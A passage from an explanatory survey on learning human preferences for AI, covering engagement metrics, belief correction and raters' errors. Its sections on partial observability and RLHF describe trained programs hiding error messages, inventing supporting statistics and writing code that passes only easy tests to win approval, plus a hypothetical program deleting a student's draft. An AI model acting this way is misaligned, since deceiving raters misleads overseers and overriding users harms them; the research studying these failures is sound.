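average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, system 2 never opens the app. For example, suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
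| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

If a platform measures only session length, its results will seem to keep improving until the user suddenly leaves. Content that had no pull on system 1 but held system 2's interest for longer could also have produced sessions of 19 items, and the user would then have gained 19 instead of 1. The platform's data would look the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to benefit its users, so the harm comes entirely from treating engagement as preference. They also show that some increase in moreishness can leave the user better off if more moreish content is also more valuable to system 2, although the level that maximizes session length still gives the user no benefit.

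Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, but their model does not establish this. The model also gives system 1 a payoff from each item, but leaves it out of the user's benefit. Leaving it out seems right for someone who regrets eating the chips, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys an idle evening and vaguely feels that they shouldn't.

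### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Twitter's ranking algorithm in 2023 predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet, for example by replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets it selected with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

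Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24), and they left users feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So users' behavior conflicted modestly with their stated preferences, and the conflict came from political tweets.

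Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each user's tweets by stated preference. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per user to rank, half of them chosen for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed. Still, people don't necessarily become fairer when they stop to think about what they want to see.

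In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to express the values they said they held (an average correlation of 0.30), while posts that the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with those values (−0.15). People's likes and reposts also fitted their stated values, but their replies did so much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. The algorithm may promote mismatched posts partly because people reply to posts they object to, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin, though, because the team recorded only about 65 of them and hasn't tested whether they cause the mismatch. Following, liking and replying are all choices, so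 what a platform learns about people's values depends on which choices it counts.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender for the preferences people would like to have, which are a kind of *meta-preference* (a preference about one's own preferences). They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to, and used the answers to train programs that predict both. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants: the one the person was predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. The program for actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the program for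 ideal preferences an article with personal finance tips.

For 2,504 participants, the two programs would have recommended different articles. Of these, 52% chose to read the article matched to their actual preferences and 40% chose the one matched to their ideal preferences. Everyone then had to read the article they had been given. On a seven-point scale, people given "ideal" articles enjoyed them less than people given "actual" ones (3.52 against 4.02), but felt better off for having read them (3.91 against 3.20) and considered them a better use of their time (4.26 against 3.87). They also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service.

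The experiment shows that a program can learn people's ideals from their behavior, and that people give it credit for following those ideals. It is weaker evidence that people were better off, because they reported this themselves right after reading one article. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance will probably also think that reading about it helped them. The team did not check whether anyone's finances improved.

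### When statements and choices conflict

Neither statements nor choices are automatically a reliable guide to what people value. The choice to follow an account fits people's values fairly well, whereas the three stated scores for "Hello" didn't reflect any values. Quick ratings can also have the same faults as clicks. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to several chatbots without knowing which was which. People preferred the versions trained on PRISM ratings to the original model, but those versions were also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues worry that such traits please people now and harm them later, but their experiment did not follow participants for long enough to test this.

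A natural rule is to trust whichever preference the person has thought about more. This works for the smoker who wishes to quit and the guest with the chips, but it can fail when the considered ideal comes from other people. Someone may say they would ideally read the finance article because it sounds respectable, and in that case their enjoyment of the scandal is the better guide. Edelman and colleagues argue that every such rule brings in a judgment from outside the preferences. Somebody has to decide what counts as addiction before setting aside choices made under it, or what counts as full information before asking what a person would want with it.

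When what people say they want conflicts with what they choose, the best response is often to look for evidence of which preference they want to win. The host can ask whether the guest would like the bowl moved. People also show how they see their own temptations when they act to limit them, as heavy users do when they delete their accounts. This evidence can be wrong too, since a person may delete an account in a bad mood and miss it the next day. But it is still relevant, whereas another hundred hours of scrolling would not show which preference the person wants to win.

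If a person has no stable preference, there may be nothing to correct. The person who scored "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 was not missing a fact about greetings. If a long explanation of greetings left that person with a firm view, it would have created the preference rather than uncovered it. A developer can reasonably accept either answer in such cases.

Constructed preferences are harder, because the considerations behind them may be stable even when the choice isn't. Someone who picks one patient to receive a kidney on Monday and another on Tuesday may care on both days about years of life gained and about dependent children, but not have settled how to weigh one against the other. Facts can correct that person's estimate of the years gained, but they won't determine how much those years should count against the needs of dependent children.

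## Feedback given on false beliefs

A choice based on a false belief is still evidence of what someone wants, as long as an observer knows what they believed. *Belief correction* uses this evidence to work out what the person would choose if their wants stayed the same but their false beliefs were replaced with true ones.

Yudkowsky suggested correcting false beliefs inside a model of the person, in a comment on the post crazy88 co-wrote about the glass of bleach. Yudkowsky wanted steps that a programmer could carry out. A chess programmer can work from the instruction to look for moves that lead to a won position, even if no computer could finish the search, but not from the instruction to make "good moves", meaning wise and well-informed ones. Similarly, "give people what they would want if they knew better" is usable only once somebody has said which parts of the person to keep and which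 to replace. Yudkowsky presents belief correction as the basic step in coherent extrapolated volition, a larger proposal for what a very capable AI should aim at.

### The bleach example in numbers

Suppose a thirsty person values drinking water at 1, drinking bleach at −100 and leaving the glass alone at 0. They think there is a 0.1% chance that the glass contains bleach. To them, drinking is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they drink 71% of the time.

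In fact the glass contains bleach. A program that assumes people know what they are choosing will take the 71% as a measure of how much this person likes bleach, and will score drinking it at +0.9. A program that takes the person's belief into account will instead write an equation, with *w* for the value of water and *b* for the value of bleach:

0.999*w* + 0.001*b* = 0.899

The true values satisfy this equation, but so do *w* = 0.8 and *b* = 99.8, which describe someone who loves bleach but rarely expects to get any. Watching the same choice again would make the estimate of 0.899 more precise, but it wouldn't show which values are the true ones.

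A choice made with a different belief would show it. Suppose another glass smells faintly of chlorine, and the person thinks there is a 2% chance that it holds bleach. Drinking is now worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = −1.02 to them, and they drink 27% of the time. That gives a second equation, 0.98*w* + 0.02*b* = −1.02, and only *w* = 1 and *b* = −100 satisfy both. The program can now replace the person's belief about the first glass with the fact that it holds bleach. Drinking from it is then worth −100, so the corrected model almost never does, and it picks water if any is within reach.

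The program doesn't have to be certain that the glass contains bleach before warning the person. With these values, drinking is not worth the risk for this person once the chance of bleach passes 1 in 101. A program that estimates the chance at 10% should therefore warn them, even though the glass is probably safe.

The learner needs information about what the person believed. If it used 1% instead of 2%, it would infer values of 1.1 for water and −212 for bleach, which are exaggerated but harmless. If it swapped the two beliefs, it would infer −1.1 for water and about +100 for bleach, and these values would still match both drinking rates exactly.

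Yudkowsky also warns that an accurate model of a human would be very messy, and that extracting consistent values from it would take more than replacing one part. For example, someone who recoils from the smell of chlorine may not know whether they think it is dangerous or simply dislike it.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who judge AI systems are often in the drinker's position. A chatbot that searches the web or runs software does much of its work out of sight, and the rater sees only the result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such raters. Their model has four parts:

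- Each run of the program, *s*, has a true value to the rater, G(*s*).
- The rater sees only a record of the run, *o*, such as a log file.
- From the record, the rater forms a belief B(*s* | *o*), which gives a probability to each run that could have produced it.
- The rater estimates the record's value by averaging G(*s*) over those probabilities, and chooses between two records by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the estimates.

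Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything. If they don't, then with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each run looks to them, and training pushes the program to look as good as possible.

The program that looks best to raters may not be the best one. Lang and colleagues proved that when it isn't, the trained program must have at least one of two faults, compared with the best possible program. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes raters overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, it makes raters underestimate it less, but does a worse job as a result. The proof starts from the fact that how good a program looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The trained program looks better than the best possible program but is worse, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The theorem assumes that the same events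 always leave the same record, but it doesn't assume that the program intends anything.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the faults with a program that installs software while a rater reads the log. In one example, the program has installed a graphics driver and can either stop or try to add CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. It can also hide any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the program is as likely to have tried, failed and hidden the error as it is to have never tried.

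In the other example, the program has installed the programming language Python and can try to add NumPy, a mathematics package. By default, a successful installation of NumPy leaves nothing in the log. A "verbose" setting records it, but fills the log with details that the rater would rather not read. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, this rater gives only a 10% chance that the program installed it. With each attempt succeeding half the time, the options compare as follows:

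| What the program does next | Average true value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: stop | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA: try, and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CUDA: try, and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| NumPy: stop | 1 | 1.5 |
| NumPy: try, with the default log | 3 | 0.75 |
| NumPy: try, with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the CUDA example, RLHF trains the program to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The rater values a visible failure at −4 but a silent log at −2, so the program gets a higher rating by hiding a failure. Hiding it stops helping only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

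In the NumPy example, RLHF trains the program to produce the verbose log, which annoys the rater but proves that the program did the work. This is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

A more trusting rater would not solve the NumPy problem. If the rater gave a 90% chance that a silent log meant success, the program would get the highest rating by stopping after Python and getting credit for an installation it never attempted. The default log is the best choice, but no level of trust would earn it the highest rating, because stopping leaves the same log as a silent success and avoids the risk of a visible failure.

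### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

If developers knew what raters believed, they could fit the rewards to those beliefs, as the program did with the two glasses. Lang and colleagues worked out what would remain undetermined. If some change to the values, G′, averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every record, the rater would make the same choices with or without it, so no number of comparisons could detect it. If no such change is possible, the comparisons determine the value of every run, apart from an arbitrary zero point.

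In the NumPy example, no such change is possible. In other logs, Python followed by a failed attempt at NumPy is worth 0 and a failed attempt by itself is worth −1, so Python alone must be worth 1. A rater who gives a 10% chance to a silent success values the silent log at 1.5, so 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (value of a silent success) = 1.5, and a silent success is worth 6.

The ratings in the CUDA example don't determine how much each kind of successful installation is worth. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the program had switched off error messages, so the rater's estimate is always an average of the two cases. If the rater thinks them equally likely and the average is 11, both could be worth 11, or success with error messages switched off could be worth 21 and ordinary success 1. A program that learned the second pair of values would switch off error messages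 every time.

Lang and colleagues tried four versions of these examples with simulated raters. Standard RLHF chose the wrong behavior in all four. A method given the rater's beliefs chose the right behavior in three, though one of these was by luck, because the comparisons didn't determine the answer. They also proved that when the comparisons fully determine the values, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the learned values. When they don't, some of the values that fit the comparisons can lead to worse behavior than training the program to look good.

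People rarely have a probability in mind for every possible run of a program. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a simpler model, in which the rater notices certain features and adds up how much each one matters. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that these raters thought they had seen a grasp could credit their approval to grasping.

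In their model, a rater can also keep making a mistake without spoiling the result. Suppose a rater scores a piece of working code +1 without noticing that it has a security flaw. If the rater never notices any flaw, the scores are compatible with either loving flaws or hating them. But suppose the rater gives −4 to another piece of code that differs only in having a flaw the rater can see. A flaw must then lower the score by 5, so a program that detects the flaw in the first piece can correct that piece's score from +1 to −4. The rater has to catch some flaws, but not all, and the same goes for everything else that matters.

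### Do chatbots learn to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a small language model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge whether each choice was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own test cases.

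The team trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model fitted to general chatbot comparisons. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. People's approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed:

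| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain why people did worse. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet the evaluator caught only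 the untrained model's error. When the team rewarded models for being correct, the models improved, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

Later work found serious problems with the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and a longer post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although passages averaged about 5,000. The model therefore couldn't have known the answers to most questions. The reward models didn't see the passages at all, so they could judge an argument only by how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

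They then reran the version with general comparisons, using full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose along with reward. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore can't explain all of the original result, and the newer model or its reasoning may also have mattered. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the other two versions. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

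Wen's team replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Their paper had mentioned neither choice and had presented the setup as ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

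The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the dispute is about why the models became misleading. The question-answering model had been trained on documents that neither it nor its judge could read, so it had little to improve except its style. A model that can find the right answer can also win approval by giving it, which is what happened in the corrected experiment. The results are therefore good evidence about feedback from judges who can't check answers, but weak evidence about how often chatbots learn to mislead when they can find the right answer.

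### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters can also be wrong about the AI itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a rater comparing two clips of a self-driving car. In one clip the car takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never slips. If the rater picks the cliff road because they assume the car drives perfectly, a car that learns from that choice but sometimes slips may go over the edge.

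The experiment testing this used a simulated grid with cliffs, where the program slipped, making a random move, at a fixed rate. Results were usually best when the simulated rater knew that rate. A program that never slipped scored 7.9 with an accurate rater and 3.5 with one who thought it slipped half the time. A program that slipped half the time scored −7.4 with an accurate rater and −8.5 with one who assumed it never slipped. But when the program slipped 10% of the time, the rater who assumed it never slipped got better results than the accurate one.

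Dandekar and colleagues also showed people a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Those who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, there were 46 people in each group, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only the answers people gave with the highest confidence.

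Correcting beliefs is less straightforward here than with the glass. The glass contains bleach whatever the person thinks, but how well the car will drive depends partly on the feedback it gets. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that would produce the best car after training. Nobody can know beforehand which belief that is, so a developer who wants to correct the rater's belief can only replace it with a forecast.

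### Where the belief model would come from

The most direct way to find out what people believe is to ask them. A rater could say whether the robot is holding the ball, and the drinker could say what is in the glass. It is better to ask before people choose, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people may explain a choice afterward with reasons they never had. But the developer has to know which belief to ask about, and a rater who missed a security flaw won't mention it. Developers can partly avoid this problem by paying for a few careful evaluations in which raters see everything, or by collecting hindsight feedback once the consequences are visible.

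A program can also try to learn beliefs and wants together. In 2020 Gong and Zhang proposed a way to do this for people who misunderstand how an environment works. Marklund and Van Roy's method learns a person's expectations about the future alongside the rewards. They tested it on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered nearly the same rewards from both. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons for a grid of 25 squares, and more when expectations had a larger influence on the choices. Learning was faster when the clips being compared ended in the same place, because the person's expectations then cancel out. The simulated people also chose exactly as the method assumed, which real people may not.

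Lang and Forré propose using AI models to estimate what raters believe. In the simplest case, the rater lacks some information but would understand it if shown it. Developers could then fit the reward model using only what the rater saw, and give it the full record when it scores the program's behavior. Standard RLHF can fail in this case because the reward model may receive information the rater didn't see and wrongly attribute the rater's approval to it.

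If the rater sees everything but doesn't understand it, hiding information from the reward model won't help. Lang and Forré suggest instructing an AI model to think about the material as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model as a stand-in, since it might have the same blind spots as people. They call these ideas speculative and have not tested them. An AI can imitate a person's answers without representing the person's beliefs internally, and an earlier version of a model may be confused about different things than people are.

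A wrong belief model is also hard to detect. The program that swapped the 0.1% and the 2% matched both drinking rates perfectly and concluded that the person loved bleach. A program with such a model could override someone who understood the situation and attribute their objections to ignorance. Observing the same person more would not be enough to rule this out, because without further assumptions any behavior fits many combinations of wants and errors.

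## Telling what a person wants from how the person errs

Besides having false beliefs, people give in to temptation, misjudge how long things take and act out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat all such errors together. They explain a person's choices, which are all an observer sees, by a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the planner is the rule, including any errors, by which the person turns wants into choices.

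Suppose a woman sets an alarm for six every evening and puts her running shoes by the bed. Every morning she turns the alarm off and sleeps until eight. Each row of this table pairs a planner with a set of wants, and all five pairs predict what she does:

| How she turns wants into choices | What she wants | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| She plans well in the evening but gives in to temptation at six | To run | An alarm on the other side of the room |
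| She overestimates how rested she will be | To run if rested, and otherwise to sleep | A later alarm, and a run after work |
| She makes no errors | To set the alarm each evening and turn it off each morning | Leaving things as they are |
| She always picks the worst option available | To leave the alarm unset, and to get up if it rings | Hiding the alarm, and pulling her out of bed if it rings anyway |
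| She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Nothing at all | Nothing, because every outcome is equally good |

Most people would choose one of the first two rows, and watching her longer could help them decide which. If she buys a clock that rolls away when it rings, she probably expects to be tempted, which favors the first row. But the purchase doesn't count against the last three rows. In the third she also wants a clock that rolls away, in the fourth she also wants not to have one, and in the fifth buying it was part of the routine.

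### Why every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this always happens. The proof is short:

1. Write down what the woman would do in every possible situation. Assume that the program already has this complete list, so that it has nothing left to learn by watching her.
2. Pick any reward function at all, such as one that gives points only for stepping in puddles.
3. Define a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and returns the list from step 1.
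4. Put the two together. The pair predicts everything she does.

Step 2 allowed any reward function, so every reward function fits her behavior perfectly. Such results are called *no free lunch* theorems, because they show that a method can't learn anything without assumptions.

Explanations like the one in the fourth row are constructed differently. If we take any pair that fits her behavior and reverse the sign of every reward, the best outcome becomes the worst. If the planner then reverses the signs again before it plans, the two changes cancel out and the behavior stays the same. So for every explanation on which she wants to run, there is another on which she wants to avoid running and is hopeless at getting what she wants.

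Seeing a person in varied situations can help a program a great deal if it knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that learned rewards carry over to new environments if the observed environments differ in enough ways. If the program doesn't know the planner, more environments don't help, because the list in step 1 already covers all of them. Real programs don't have that list, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can use an agent's past behavior to predict what it will do in new settings.

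A program that makes no assumptions about the planner has no safe course of action. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the program does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make the resulting loss at least half of the worst possible.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

The planner in step 3 looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived theories by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They then argue as follows:

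1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can reproduce the behavior by running one on the other. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself.
2. The absurd pairs need little more than that description. For the third row, the reward function is "one point for whatever she does, and none for anything else", and the planner is "take the action with the most points". The fourth row is the same with the signs reversed. For the fifth row, the planner is the description and every reward is zero.
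3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior has to reproduce the behavior and identify which parts of it are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of additional information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to state how much of each price was error. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

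Much of the case against Occam's razor depends on the conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. "About as short" means within some fixed number of bits, and a preference for simplicity normally halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a twenty-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about a million times as likely. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, the razor might still select it. Even then, the reversed explanation would be a problem, because it is only a couple of minus signs longer. A program would favor "she wants to run" over "she wants to avoid running" by a small margin, and only because the first explanation is slightly shorter.

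Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. The length of an explanation depends on the programming language. One could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but only by already knowing which explanation is sensible. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the absurd pairs, because they can run about as fast as any other. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes the three pairs above but allows others that divide the behavior between the two.

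### Assuming a form for human error

A program therefore needs some assumption that it can't infer from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They think people share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

One option is to specify in advance what errors people make. Evans and colleagues allow for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is a constant. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes. Unlike a naive planner, a sophisticated one foresees this change and avoids the temptation.

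In one example, a person eats twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian cafe, taking a long route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. A program that allowed for temptation calculated a 59% chance that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought so too. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe trip as a random error. The comparison shows that the first program's reasoning is natural, but not that it is right, because the diner was fictional and had no real preference to check. The human judges were also almost evenly split.

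The discounting formula doesn't determine which of the person's values count as their preference. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value of each meal as the preference, which makes choosing the donuts a lapse. The formula would predict the same meals if they had used the discounted value at the moment of choice instead, but then the person would have wanted the donuts on those two days.

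Economists have similar results. In *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, Ke (2018) gives rules for how people make mistakes. Under these rules, a person's choices determine both a single true preference and a tendency to err. The rules meet the theorem's requirement by excluding all but one explanation. But a person whose choices obey the rules might still have a different planner and different wants from the ones the rules imply.

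Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe what can happen when a program assumes the wrong kind of error. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student's actual error was underestimating the time. A program built to account only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

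### Learning the errors where the goal is known

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who always does the worst thing for the opposite goal is also consistent, so they also made one of two other assumptions. In one version, they first trained the program on tasks with the person's goal given. In the other, the program started with a planner that makes no errors and adjusted it to fit the person's behavior.

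They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around a grid, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. They scored each program by the share of the available reward it would collect by acting on the wants it had inferred. Assuming people make no errors gave an average of 67%, and assuming they make random errors gave 80%. Learning the planner gave 90% with known goals and 86% when the program started from the assumption that people make no errors.

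When Shah and colleagues removed both assumptions, the program collected just 3% of the reward. Yet it predicted behavior better than any of the others, so anyone who judged the programs by their predictions would have picked the worst one. For an error-free person on new grids, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 60% to 64% for the programs above. It collected the same reward for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that it had used the planner to explain nearly all of their behavior and learned nothing about what they wanted, much as in the fifth row of the table.

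Learning the planner reduced performance because the neural network that represented it was only approximate. For the error-free person, an exact planner collected 98% of the reward and the learned ones about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of not having to assume a particular error.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the loss by not modeling the planner. They train a network on examples of behavior paired with the goal behind it, so that it learns to infer the goal directly from the behavior. On the grids from Shah and colleagues' study, the network recovered nearly all of the reward for every kind of simulated person. It also worked when a robot arm only reached toward the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A second program trained on the inferred rewards moved the object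 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The method worked even when the behavior was consistently wrong, such as when the arm always reached for a point offset from the real goal, as long as the behavior still indicated which goal was meant.

The method needs many examples with known goals. The standard setup had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward labels each, which are easy to produce in a simulator because the researchers write the rewards themselves. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the method failed almost completely on the harder task. It also needs the same kind of behavior in training and in use.

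For people, that condition may be harder to meet than the need for many examples. Researchers can give volunteers a goal, such as earning money in a game, and measure how they fall short. But Shah and colleagues point out that people probably make different errors in different tasks, so someone's mistakes in a driving game may be little help in explaining why she turns off her alarm. Researchers could use her mornings as training examples only if they already knew whether she wanted to run.

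### Using speech and knowledge of psychology

Asking her what she wants does not solve the problem, because the list of everything she would do includes everything she would say, so the proof applies to speech as well. A planner can turn wants into misleading statements as easily as into bad choices. Relying on speech assumes that, at least in some conditions, what people say about their wants is more reliable than what they do. Somebody has to specify those conditions, because she will say in the evening that she wants to run and at six that she wants to sleep.

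Speech can still reveal things that choices can't. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) describe a person who dislikes getting less money than somebody else, but dislikes hurting others even more. This person will never pay to reduce the other's share, so no choice will show the envy, though the person could tell you about it. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports a similar gap for agents in a navigation task. The agents' actions alone revealed their motivations almost perfectly, but their belief systems less than half the time. The paper recommends asking agents to explain their decisions.

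Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging by her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging by how confident he looks. These wants are exact opposites, but if you could read the steps of her reasoning, you could see whether they used the cards or Bob's face. With a real brain, though, you would first have to work out which activity stands for the cards, and that requires interpretation too.

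Language models offer a way to use normative assumptions without writing them all down. Their training text contains many human judgments about when people act against their own interests, so a chatbot would presumably reject the last three rows of the table. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests what a person might believe and want, so researchers don't have to list every possible explanation in advance. A separate calculation then works out how well each suggestion explains the person's actions. The paper combines the two partly because evaluations from 2023 had found language models passing tests of this kind of reasoning by using shallow shortcuts that failed on harder cases.

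Using a language model as a stand-in for a person is riskier than using one as a judge. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how people and five models chose their own goals. Most of the models were more inclined than people to choose easy goals and to repeat their last choice, and most favored the first goal on the list. Newer models may do better, and choosing a goal is a different skill from recognizing someone else's goal.

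Even a perfect model of human judgment would rely on the assumption that common human judgments are the right standard. That assumption is a reasonable way to rule out the possibility that someone secretly loves puddles. It helps less when people disagree, as Americans and Indians did about the same behavior, because a more accurate model would just reproduce their disagreement more accurately.

### When the assumed errors are wrong

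Any account of how people err will be imperfect, so it matters how much harm a small mistake in it can do. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that one large mistake, wrongly treating people's errors as random, did far more damage than the errors themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one farther away, and the program infers that the person values the small reward nearly as much. When the program accounted for the kind of error a person made, some errors even made the person's wants easier to infer.

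For small mistakes, the evidence is mixed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an account of human error can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very wrong reward function. Their proof uses an imaginary person whose behavior differs from the assumed behavior at precisely the actions that the program happened to record. They think this is unlikely in practice, and give a condition under which it can't happen:

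average error in the learned reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average gap between assumed and real behavior

The error is the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters, and the gap is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant *c* is larger when behavior gives sharper evidence about the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many but not all natural human errors satisfy this condition.

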